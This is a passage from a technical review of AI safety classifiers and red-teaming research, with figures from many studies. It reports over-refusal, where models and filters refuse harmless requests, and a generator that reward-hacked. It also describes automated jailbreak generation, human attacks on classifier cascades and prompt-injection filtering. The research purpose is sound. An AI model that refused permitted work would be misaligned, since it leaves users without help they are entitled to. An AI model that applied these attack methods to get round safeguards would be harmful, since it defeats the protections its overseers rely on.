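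Cunningham and colleagues' solution was the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. An existing request classifier worked well in this role without special training. It used about 50% more compute than the separate classifiers, so they put a lighter first stage in front of it. Viola and Jones saved computing time with a similar cascade, but they trained each later stage on false positives from the stages before it, while Cunningham and colleagues trained both stages on data from the same synthetic pipeline.

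The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the chat model's internal activations as input. The chat model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

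The probe has to learn from labels for whole exchanges, although a harmful answer may begin with several harmless paragraphs. Cunningham and colleagues average its raw scores over 16 tokens and give the loss at position $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of -4. In a harmful exchange, this lets the probe give low scores to the harmless opening without much penalty. In a harmless exchange, it concentrates training on the passages that come closest to a false alarm, much as online hard example mining picked out the worst regions of a photograph.

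The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and a fine-tuned language model were less closely related than the scores of two fine-tuned models. Averaging a probe's scores with a separate classifier's therefore gave better protection than either alone, for the same reason that combining two networks helped Rowley and colleagues.

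The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested with human attackers. A serious flaw is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws found | Attackers' queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
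| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly needs much less computation, since it sent only about 5.5% of traffic to its second stage. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, measured over a month from December 2025. That figure includes correct refusals, so the system wrongly refused at most that share. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% reported a year earlier, but their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement came before the new design.

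The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious flaw, and none of their attacks answered all eight questions at half the usual detail. But serious flaws are so rare that chance strongly affects how many are found. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a one in nine chance of revealing no more than one. At the exchange classifier's rate, that chance is about one in five. The systems also protected different chat models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed half of the questions and the payments during the programme. All three newer systems had lower rates than the old one, which makes a real improvement more likely, but their order could easily be due to chance.

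Cunningham and colleagues suggest improving the training data with automated red teaming and with examples closer to real traffic. Experts outside the bounty programme have already used automated tools, along with a great deal of effort, to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

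## 2023 to 2026: harmless requests blocked because they resemble attacks

Training on generated attacks can teach a model to refuse anything written in the style of an attack. In the WildJailbreak experiments, a chat model whose safety data contained only harmful requests refused more than half of the harmless requests that used the same disguises. The model had learned a rule that held in its training data but not among ordinary users, which is another effect of distribution skew. Researchers have since built tests for this kind of over-refusal and tried several ways to prevent it.

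### How a frame or a word becomes evidence

Suppose a classifier trains on 10,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. A role-play frame, which asks the chat model to answer as a fictional character, appears in 6,000 of the harmful requests but in only 60 of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a feature $w$ multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by

$$\frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{harmless})}$$

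For the frame this ratio is 0.6/0.006, or 100, and 99% of the framed requests in the training set are harmful.

The classifier could learn to ignore the frame and classify requests by what the user is asking for, but the frame is much easier to recognise. If it relies on the frame alone, its score for framed requests settles at about 0.99, where two gradients cancel. The 60 harmless requests push the score down with a total gradient of 60 × 0.99 = 59.4, and the 6,000 harmful ones push it up with 6,000 × 0.0099 = 59.4. To reduce the loss further, the classifier has to learn a feature that separates the harmless requests from the harmful ones, and 60 harmless examples may be too few for that.

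In real traffic, the frame may be much weaker evidence. If 2% of harmless requests use it, perhaps because people are writing fiction or playing games, the ratio is 30. If 0.1% of all requests are harmful, a request with the frame has only a 2.9% chance of being harmful. Alarming words can mislead a classifier in the same way. Adding harmless requests with the same frame or word to the training set lowers the ratio there. When the feature is equally common in both classes, the ratio is 1 and a classifier can't use the feature alone to tell them apart.

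### Two tests of over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use figures of speech, such as killing time at an airport. Others ask about violence in a video game, the meaning of an alarming word, a historical event or a fictional character's private details. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these, so the researchers also wrote 200 harmful questions by changing as few words as possible in the harmless ones.

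They tested some models with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation.

| Model, 2023 | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmless questions partly refused | Harmful questions fully or partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 36% |
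| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 99.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words instead of the meaning of the sentence. They suspected that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in harmful examples in Llama 2's safety training data, but they could not check because Meta had not published it. Misread words do not explain every case, since Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in games, films and other safe settings, even though it mostly recognised the setting.

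The measured rate also depends on who or what decides which answers count as refusals. For Llama 2 with its original prompt, human annotators classified 59.6% of the answers to harmless questions as full or partial refusals. A program that looked for typical refusal phrases counted 48.4%, and GPT-4 counted 36%. The program also misclassified condolences about a dead hamster as a refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used WildGuard as the refusal classifier for XSTest. If WildGuard's output lacked the expected text, the evaluation counted the answer as compliance, which could make over-refusal look rarer than it was.

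XSTest soon became too easy, with Llama 3 70B answering nearly all of its harmless questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of prompts to build a larger, harder test. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each one into five that were meant to be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers added 600 harmful ones for contrast.

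Cui and colleagues also built a hard set of about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. This applies hard-negative mining to a test set, which inflates the measured error rate. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full collection but 99.8% of the hard set. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the full collection as a better guide to normal use. Models whose refusals helped select the prompts will also look worse than the others. Llama 2 70B refused 96.0% of the hard set and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3.0%, but some of that difference may come from the selection.

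The selection may also have concentrated labelling errors. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts their voting models accept are actually harmful. In a collection of 80,000, that would be up to about 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard set, and a well-trained model should refuse them. GPT-4o refused only 6.7% of the hard set, which suggests that few of the prompts in it are blatantly harmful. However, GPT-4o may make the same kinds of mistakes as GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model that was one of the three voters.

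Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A system prompt that asked for both helpfulness and safety raised both kinds of refusal, but the amounts varied by model. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% more harmful prompts and only 10% more harmless ones. How many more harmless prompts a model refuses as it becomes safer can therefore depend on how its developer trained it.

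### Scores in 2026

*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that the correlation persists in newer models, with a value of 0.836 on a test with newly generated prompts. The Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98% to 99% but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts. Across models, refusals were most common for harmless prompts about hate and discrimination (16.3%) and sensitive history or politics (13.3%), and much rarer for those about illegal activities (3.3%). Models' rankings on OR-Bench agreed fairly well with those on the new test, but XSTest had a weak negative correlation with it. A good XSTest score is therefore poor evidence that a recent model avoids over-refusal in general, as Röttger and colleagues had warned.

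*aiXamine* (2026) also found that results depend on the test. Gemini 3, Grok 3 and GPT-4o were among the best at answering harmless questions across four tests. Two models that anyone can download, GPT-120B and GPT-20B, did notably badly on OR-Bench but well on the other tests.

The differences between tests are much larger in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of trials on twelve harmless biology research prompts, each run five times. Across all the trials, which also included more dangerous requests, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of questions about laboratory procedures, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 requests, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. The two tests used different questions and different versions of Claude, so the contrast does not show that Anthropic solved the problem between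 versions. The 91.7% figure also depends heavily on which twelve prompts the researchers picked.

### Mining a chat model's own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, applied hard-example mining to refusals and measured what it cost harmless users. They trained the chat models Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B to refuse harmful requests by themselves, and did not train a separate safety classifier. Their method has four steps:

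1. The chat model answers 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, 64 times each.
2. Three guard models judge every answer, and the majority decides whether it is harmful.
3. The share of harmful answers becomes the request's difficulty score. Requests with a score of 0 or 1 drop out.
4. The model trains on the remaining requests, hardest first, each paired with one of its own harmless answers.

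Repeated sampling gives more information than the single pass of earlier mining loops. A request that succeeds 5% of the time would usually look solved after one try, but over 64 tries it scores about 0.05. For the 8B model, 2,607 requests never succeeded, five always did, and 2,388 succeeded only some of the time. Gupta and colleagues reported results after training on the hardest half. They expected the other half to teach the model little, because most of its requests had succeeded in no more than three of the 64 tries.

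They compared this with training on a random half of the same requests and, as a control, on ordinary harmless requests. In two other versions, they alternated the harmful requests with an equal number of harmless requests that used the same kinds of disguise. The table gives results for the 8B model. The first column shows how often attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded, and the others show how often the model refused harmless requests.

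| Training data, 8B model | Attacks that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused (WildJailbreak) | Disguised harmless requests refused (WildGuardMix) | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 12.8% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
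| Hardest half and disguised harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half and disguised harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on only the hardest attacks stopped most of them, but the model then refused about four in five harmless requests written in the same style. The control shows that fine-tuning itself caused only a small part of this. Refusals of plain harmless requests also rose about sevenfold, so the model had learned to do more than distrust disguised requests. Its training data contained no harmless requests, and most of the answers it learned to imitate were presumably refusals, so refusing everything would have fitted the data well. Sung's face detector had the reverse problem, missing more faces after training on thousands of additional non-faces and no new faces.

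Adding disguised harmless requests removed about half of the increase in refusals, but it also reduced the protection against attacks. On a second set of attacks, from WildGuardMix, it removed nearly all of the protection. These attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time before training, 0.3% after training on the hardest half alone, and 2.9% after training on the hardest half plus the harmless requests. With a random half plus the harmless requests, the rate was 4.4%, higher than before training. The mixed training therefore made the 8B model almost no safer against the WildGuardMix attacks, and the model refused about twice as many disguised harmless requests as it had before training.

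The 3B model showed the same pattern, with larger changes in both directions.

| Training data, 3B model | Attacks that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused (WildJailbreak) | Disguised harmless requests refused (WildGuardMix) | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
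| Hardest half and disguised harmless | 3.4% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| Random half and disguised harmless | 6.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

Mixed training still clearly helped this model on WildGuardMix. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time before training and 1.8% after training on the hardest half with harmless requests added.

### What the hardest half bought

Without harmless requests in the training data, using the hardest half of the attacks instead of a random half made little difference, because both stopped nearly everything. With harmless requests included, the hardest half reduced successful attacks by about three percentage points more than the random half did on both models, but it also raised refusals of disguised harmless requests by 11 to 19 points more. Choosing harder examples therefore made the models refuse more often without clearly improving how well they distinguished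 harmful requests from harmless ones.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model learned finer distinctions from the random half because that half included easier attacks. The training order may also have contributed, since the model saw the hardest half in order of difficulty and the random half in random order. The researchers report one training run of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

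The harmless half of the mix was also easier than it needed to be. Gupta and colleagues had the 8B model answer each disguised harmless request four times and discarded the 9% of requests that it refused every time. The model refused 17.5% of the time overall, so the discarded requests accounted for about half of its refusals. It already complied with the remaining requests about nine times out of ten.

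The experiment therefore mined hard positives and paired them with mostly easy negatives. The filter removed harmless requests that the model always refused, because the model had no good answer of its own to imitate for them. For harmful requests that always succeed, Gupta and colleagues propose having a stronger model write a safe answer. A stronger model could also write helpful answers to the harmless requests that this one always refuses. Training on those answers would show whether mining hard negatives as well as hard positives reduces the remaining over-refusal.

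### Filters that react to single words

Over-refusal caused by single words is easiest to see in filters against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or web page, to make it do something its user did not ask for. Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard* that many of these filters treated ordinary words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack.

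The NotInject test measures this with 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three words that are much more typical of attacks than of harmless requests. To find these words, the researchers compared word frequencies in collections of both. A language model and then three security experts removed irrelevant words from the resulting list, and the same model wrote the sentences using the words that remained.

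| Filter | Harmless sentences with trigger words accepted | Other harmless text accepted | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard accepted only three of NotInject's 339 sentences. Li and Liu compare these scores with a 50% chance level, but every sentence is harmless, so a filter that flagged nothing would score 100%. Llama Guard 3's high score should therefore be weighed against the 72% of attacks it missed.

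Li and Liu started the training set for their own filter, InjecGuard, with about 76,000 public examples. They then added 435 generated attacks in formats that the public data covered poorly. These attacks made up about 0.6% of the training set, but adding them raised the share of attacks caught from 70.2% to 76.0% and lowered accuracy on NotInject from 75.2% to 64.3%.

To correct this, Li and Liu fed the trained filter every word and word fragment in the model's vocabulary, one at a time. A single word cannot be an attack, so every flag was an error. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of the flagged words, then retrained the filter from scratch with these sentences added to the training data. Accuracy on NotInject rose to 87.3%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, to 77.4%. A standard technique for discouraging such shortcuts raised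 NotInject accuracy almost as much, to 86.7%, but reduced the share of attacks caught to 65.5%.

The filter had to be retrained from scratch. When Li and Liu instead continued training the existing filter on the new sentences, its accuracy on NotInject reached only 68.1%. They did not test why, but a filter that already depends on a shortcut may need more than 1,000 sentences to unlearn it.

The improvement on NotInject probably overstates the benefit, because the same language model wrote both the test sentences and the new training sentences from the same kind of instruction. Accuracy on harmless text from other sources rose less, from 81.4% to 85.7%, but this is better evidence that the filter now gives less weight to individual words.

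### A harmless twin for each kind of harm

Counterfactual pairs address the same problem by keeping the topic and wording of a harmful request and changing its purpose. *HaloGuard 1.0*, a vendor's report on its own guard model, traces the idea to 2020 work by Kaushik and others, who edited documents just enough to reverse the correct label. Classifiers trained on the originals failed on the edited versions, and vice versa, evidently because each group had learned clues that worked in only one of the two sets.

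HaloGuard's rules divide requests into 2,940 narrow subcategories. Its developers paired each harmful subcategory with a harmless one that shares its topic and as much of its alarming vocabulary as possible, but has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as law, history, journalism or detecting crime. Arson, for instance, is paired with fire investigation, which involves many of the same words. The source data contain 155,769 harmless examples written this way.

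The developers also apply the same disguises and formats to both members of a pair, so that a role-play frame or a block of code does not reveal the label. They put both members in the same part of the data, either training or testing, because a model trained on one and tested on the other might score well by recognising the topic.

A separate set of everyday requests makes up 17% of the data. The developers distinguish two kinds of false positive: harmless requests close to a particular harm, and ordinary requests with an odd format or an aggressive tone. The pairs help mainly with the first kind, and the everyday requests with the second.

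The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests on English benchmarks. For the larger model, the HaloGuard report gives both 3.5% and 4.7%. No experiment in the report removes only the pairs, so their contribution is unknown. HaloGuard's developers also reviewed apparent errors against their own rules and judged that 97% of the reviewed false positives were real mistakes, so faulty benchmark labels explain very little of the over-flagging.

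The clearest evidence for the mechanism came from a mistake during development. An early version included translations of harmful requests but not of harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm, and rated a Chinese sentence about the nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated both the harmful and the harmless request in each pair into 46 languages.

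This only partly solved the problem. The smaller model still flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 16% to 23% in the other groups, including English. The developers blame thin coverage and say these two groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples. But by their own figures, harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic data and only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the model flagged 22.5% of harmless requests. Balancing the classes within each language is evidently not enough. The base model's knowledge of the languages or the quality of the translations could also matter.

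### What a balanced benchmark cannot measure

A classifier's false-positive rate can vary widely between benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) tests a guard model called LR-Guard on five benchmarks. The share of harmful requests in the table is calculated from the paper's other figures.

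| Test set | Share of requests that are harmful | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 44% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 95.0% |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 5.3% | 9.4% | 56.6% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 91.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 90% | 9.1% | 3.3% | 99.0% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 54% | 40.1% | 6.0% | 73.3% |

Precision is highest on WildJailbreak because nine in ten of its requests are harmful, even though the model flags more harmless requests there than on three of the other collections. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful and the error rates were the same as on ToxicChat, precision would be about 1.7%.

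Correcting for the base rate is not enough, because the false-positive rate itself changes from 4.0% to 40.1%. Labels explain part of this. A version that Islam and colleagues trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged only 16.5% of that collection's harmless requests, so the two training sets probably draw the line between harmful and harmless in different places. The kinds of harmless request also differ, and a false-positive rate is an average over whichever requests a test contains. If a share $s$ of harmless traffic resembles attacks, then

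$$F = s\,F_{\text{similar}} + (1-s)\,F_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where $F_{\text{similar}}$ is the false-positive rate on those requests and $F_{\text{ordinary}}$ the rate on the rest. XSTest and OR-Bench estimate something close to $F_{\text{similar}}$. They reveal neither $s$ nor $F_{\text{ordinary}}$, and adding an equal number of harmful requests does not help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one harmless request in 1,000 resembles an attack, and a classifier blocks 50% of those and 0.05% of the rest. Out of a million harmless requests, it blocks 500 that resemble attacks and about 500 others, or 0.1% in total. The same classifier would therefore have a false-positive rate of 50% on a benchmark of requests that resemble attacks and 0.1% on real traffic. A typical user would hardly ever notice it, but someone whose work regularly involves requests that resemble attacks might find the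 system useless. Anthropic's classifiers showed a milder version of this gap, with much higher refusal rates for chemistry questions than for general traffic.

A threshold set on real traffic can limit how many requests the classifier blocks, but it doesn't change how the classifier ranks them. If a harmless role-play request scores higher than a plainly worded harmful one, any threshold that admits the role-play also admits the harmful request. HaloGuard uses a separate threshold for each type of harm, which lets a developer be stricter about weapons than about medical advice but doesn't change the ranking within a type.

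A threshold that meets its target on overall traffic can also hide the problem. In the invented example, a random sample of 10,000 harmless requests would contain only about ten that resemble attacks, too few to measure how often the classifier blocks them. Developers therefore need a second sample of only these requests. Human reviewers can find many of them among flagged messages, but developers also need to include some that the classifier allowed. Otherwise every harmless request in the sample would be a false positive, and developers could not measure how often the classifier correctly allows such requests.

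## 2022 to 2026: classifiers that learn the attack generator instead of the harm

A classifier that has learned the style of generated attacks may miss harmful requests in any other style, as well as causing over-refusal. It can then score very well on new output from the same generator while giving little protection against real attackers. Three faults can produce this result, and each needs its own remedy:

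- The generator repeats itself, so its output exposes only a few of the target's weaknesses.
- The classifier learns habits of the generator, such as favourite phrases or formats, that real attackers do not share.
- The judge mislabels some of the output, and the classifier learns the judge's errors.

### Rewarding variety

To keep a generator from settling on a single theme, as Perez and colleagues' generator had, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for novelty. Their generator $\pi$ receives an instruction $z$ and writes an attack $x$, the target replies with $y$, and training maximises

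$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

$R(y)$ is the judge's toxicity score for the reply. The KL term keeps the generator close to an ordinary language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so its attacks stay readable. The third term rewards randomness. The novelty rewards $B_i$ compare each attack with all earlier ones. One penalises shared word sequences, and the other penalises similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A successful attack therefore gets a smaller reward each time the generator repeats it.

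When Hong and colleagues made the ordinary generator choose its words more randomly, its attacks became more varied, but still much less varied than with novelty rewards. A random generator can still alternate between a few attacks it has already learned.

In a test on Vicuna, each method generated 120,000 attacks. With novelty rewards, about 50,000 different attacks drew replies that the judge scored above 0.9, compared with about 500 for the earlier methods. The ordinary generator was also unreliable, finding 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such attacks in four training runs against GPT-3.5. However, *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues.

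Two attacks can also ask for different crimes and still use the same trick, such as a request for satire. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treated an attack's goal and its style separately. Their method, developed at OpenAI, has three steps:

1. A language model turns each of about 5,000 human-written attacks into a goal and a yes-or-no question for checking whether a reply achieves it.
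2. The generator receives a goal and writes an attack.
3. It writes four more attacks on the same goal, with the earlier ones in view, and earns more if each new one differs in style.

To measure style, they find the directions in which the goals' embeddings vary and remove them from each attack's embedding. If $\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t)$ is what remains for attempt $t$, the variety reward for attempt $T$ is

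$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\ \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\ \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

An attack loses most of this reward if it closely matches even one earlier attempt. Beutel and colleagues multiply this reward by the reward for success, so the generator must earn both to score well. They also penalise long attacks, because the generator could otherwise make its attacks look varied by adding arbitrary text.

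The table gives their results against GPT-4 Turbo. Both variety scores come from embeddings, and higher means more varied.

| Attack generator | Variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty rewards, as in Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
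| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with variety measured on style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method clearly combines variety and success better than the older ones. But an attack counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation service flagged the reply, and the same service supplied half of the success reward. Judged by the yes-or-no questions, the generators that made several attempts achieved their assigned goal only 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to ignore the goal and produce anything the service would flag.

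The method did better on prompt injection, where success was measured only by the question about the goal. The full version succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% without reinforcement learning, and lost little variety. However, Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from the generator with novelty rewards looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though its variety scores seemed high.

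*Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024), from Google, uses a stricter measure, counting an attack only if it fools the classifier and represents a type of harm missing from earlier data. Changing individual words seldom fooled the classifier. Attacks written by language models fooled it more often but mostly repeated known types of harm. The best method met both conditions only 5% of the time. The paper proposes having a language model first name a new subtype of toxicity and then rewrite existing text to fit it.

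*Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. The method generates harmful replies rather than attacks. A language model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit a list of harmful principles, and a reward model was trained to score the more harmful and coherent versions higher. The generator trained on that reward then kept repeating a few themes. When asked for help breaking into someone's photo account, it wrote about an unrelated danger.

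Fang and colleagues' remedy was to make the reward model less confident. For each pair of answers, it gives a probability that the preferred one is better, and they limited this probability to between 0.4 and 0.6 during training. Once it reaches 0.6, the loss stops falling, so training doesn't push the two rewards more than about 0.4 apart. A favourite theme then has less of an advantage. Coherence rose from 2.82 to 3.24 on a five-point scale, and a variety score that combines embeddings with a language model's ratings rose from 3.83 to 5.46. The same language model ranked the training pairs and scored the results, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences.

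None of these four projects' main results come from a safety classifier retrained on the output. Fang and colleagues state that they did not systematically evaluate such training. More varied attacks would probably make better training data, but the size of the benefit is unknown. Hartvigsen and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution, because statements that fooled a classifier twice as often were not reliably better for training one.

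### Training the generator and the classifier together

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, did retrain a classifier, and they used its errors to train the generator as well. Their guard model, DuoGuard, covers four languages, and they wanted more training data in languages other than English. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator takes a labelled example and writes several new versions in a chosen language, with instructions to preserve the label.
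2. The classifier judges the new versions.
3. The versions it misclassifies join the training set, and a new classifier trains on the whole set from scratch.
4. The generator trains on pairs of versions and learns to prefer those that the classifier got wrong.

This is Sung and Poggio's loop with a generator in place of the photographs, and it collects hard positives as well as hard negatives. Deng and colleagues analyse it as a game

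$$\min_{p_\theta}\max_{p_\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the classifier, $p_\phi$ the generator, $\tilde x$ a generated text and $y$ its label. The generator's best reply to a given classifier is

$$p_\phi(\tilde x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)\big]\Big)$$

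The constant $\beta$ therefore controls how much the generator repeats itself. Suppose two texts are equally likely under the original model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and the classifier's loss is 2 on one and 1 on the other. The generator writes the harder text 2.7 times as often when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$.

Deng and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone, and that alternating updates converge to it for a suitable $\beta$. The proof assumes each side can choose any probability distribution and find its best reply exactly. In practice, both sides are neural networks trained on limited data, and the classifier adds only the examples it got wrong to its training set. The equilibrium also concerns a generator that stays close to $p_{\text{ref}}$, so it gives no guarantee against a person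 who writes differently.

As in *ToxiGen*, the generator may also change a text's true label, and here the reward can encourage this. Suppose the generator turns a harmful text into a harmless one, and the classifier correctly gives the new version a 1% chance of being harmful. The new version is still labeled "harmful", so the generator's reward is $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6. The reward is only 0.9 for a text that really is harmful and that the classifier gives a 40% chance of being harmful. Deng and colleagues filter the data and have the generator check its own output, which should remove some of these cases.

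DuoGuard, which has 0.5 billion parameters, beat guard models of similar size by more than 20% on average across six benchmarks in four languages, and beat larger ones by about 10%. Those models also differed from DuoGuard in base model and training data, so the margins do not measure how much joint training contributed.

Joint training may also cycle through the same attacks and defenses, as Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter did when it trained only on the latest attacks. DuoGuard reduces this risk by keeping every example that fooled an earlier version. To check whether the defender has forgotten earlier attacks, researchers can test every version of the generator against every version of the defender. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with a chat model as the defender. In each round, it trained the generator to prefer attacks that had worked and the chat model to prefer its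 safe answers over its unsafe ones. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard 2.

| Attack generator | Chat model at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

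The chat models showed no sign of forgetting, since later ones resisted the older generators better and better. But the final chat model still failed against 74% of the newest generator's attacks. The generator stayed ahead of its target, unlike the one in *MART*, which eventually fell behind.

The table also shows that testing a chat model with the generator that supplied its training attacks can make the model look much safer than it is. The round 3 chat model had trained on attacks from the round 2 generator, which succeeded against it 24.9% of the time, about a third as often as the next generator. Against the round 1 model, the earlier generator succeeded 16.4% of the time and the next one 59.0%. Against the round 2 model, the rates were 14.6% and 51.5%.

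Some of the newest generator's successes may be false alarms by Llama Guard 2, which also chose its training examples. But the chat model seems to have learned more than the generator's patterns, because its failure rate on attacks written by Anthropic's crowdworkers also fell, from 20.4% to 2.5%.

### Holding out a whole family of attacks

If a developer splits generated attacks at random into training and test sets, both sets contain the same patterns from the generator. The developer then can't tell from the test whether the classifier has learned to recognize those patterns or the harm. A better test leaves a whole family of attacks out of training, such as all attacks from one generator or all that use one tactic, format or language, depending on what the developer wants to test.

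With several families, the developer trains one classifier on all of them and then one more for each family, leaving that family out. For family $g$, the cost of not having seen it is

$$\Delta_g = R_g(f_{\text{all}}) - R_g(f_{-g})$$

where $R_g$ is recall on attacks from family $g$ that neither classifier trained on, $f_{\text{all}}$ is the classifier trained on every family, and $f_{-g}$ is the one trained without $g$. A large difference means that the classifier recognises these attacks mainly because it has seen others like them.

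All versions of one original request need to be on the same side of the split, as with HaloGuard's pairs. Both classifiers need thresholds that give the same false-positive rate, because a classifier that flags more of everything will also catch more unfamiliar attacks. The test should also include harmless requests in the held-out style; otherwise, a classifier that flags anything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

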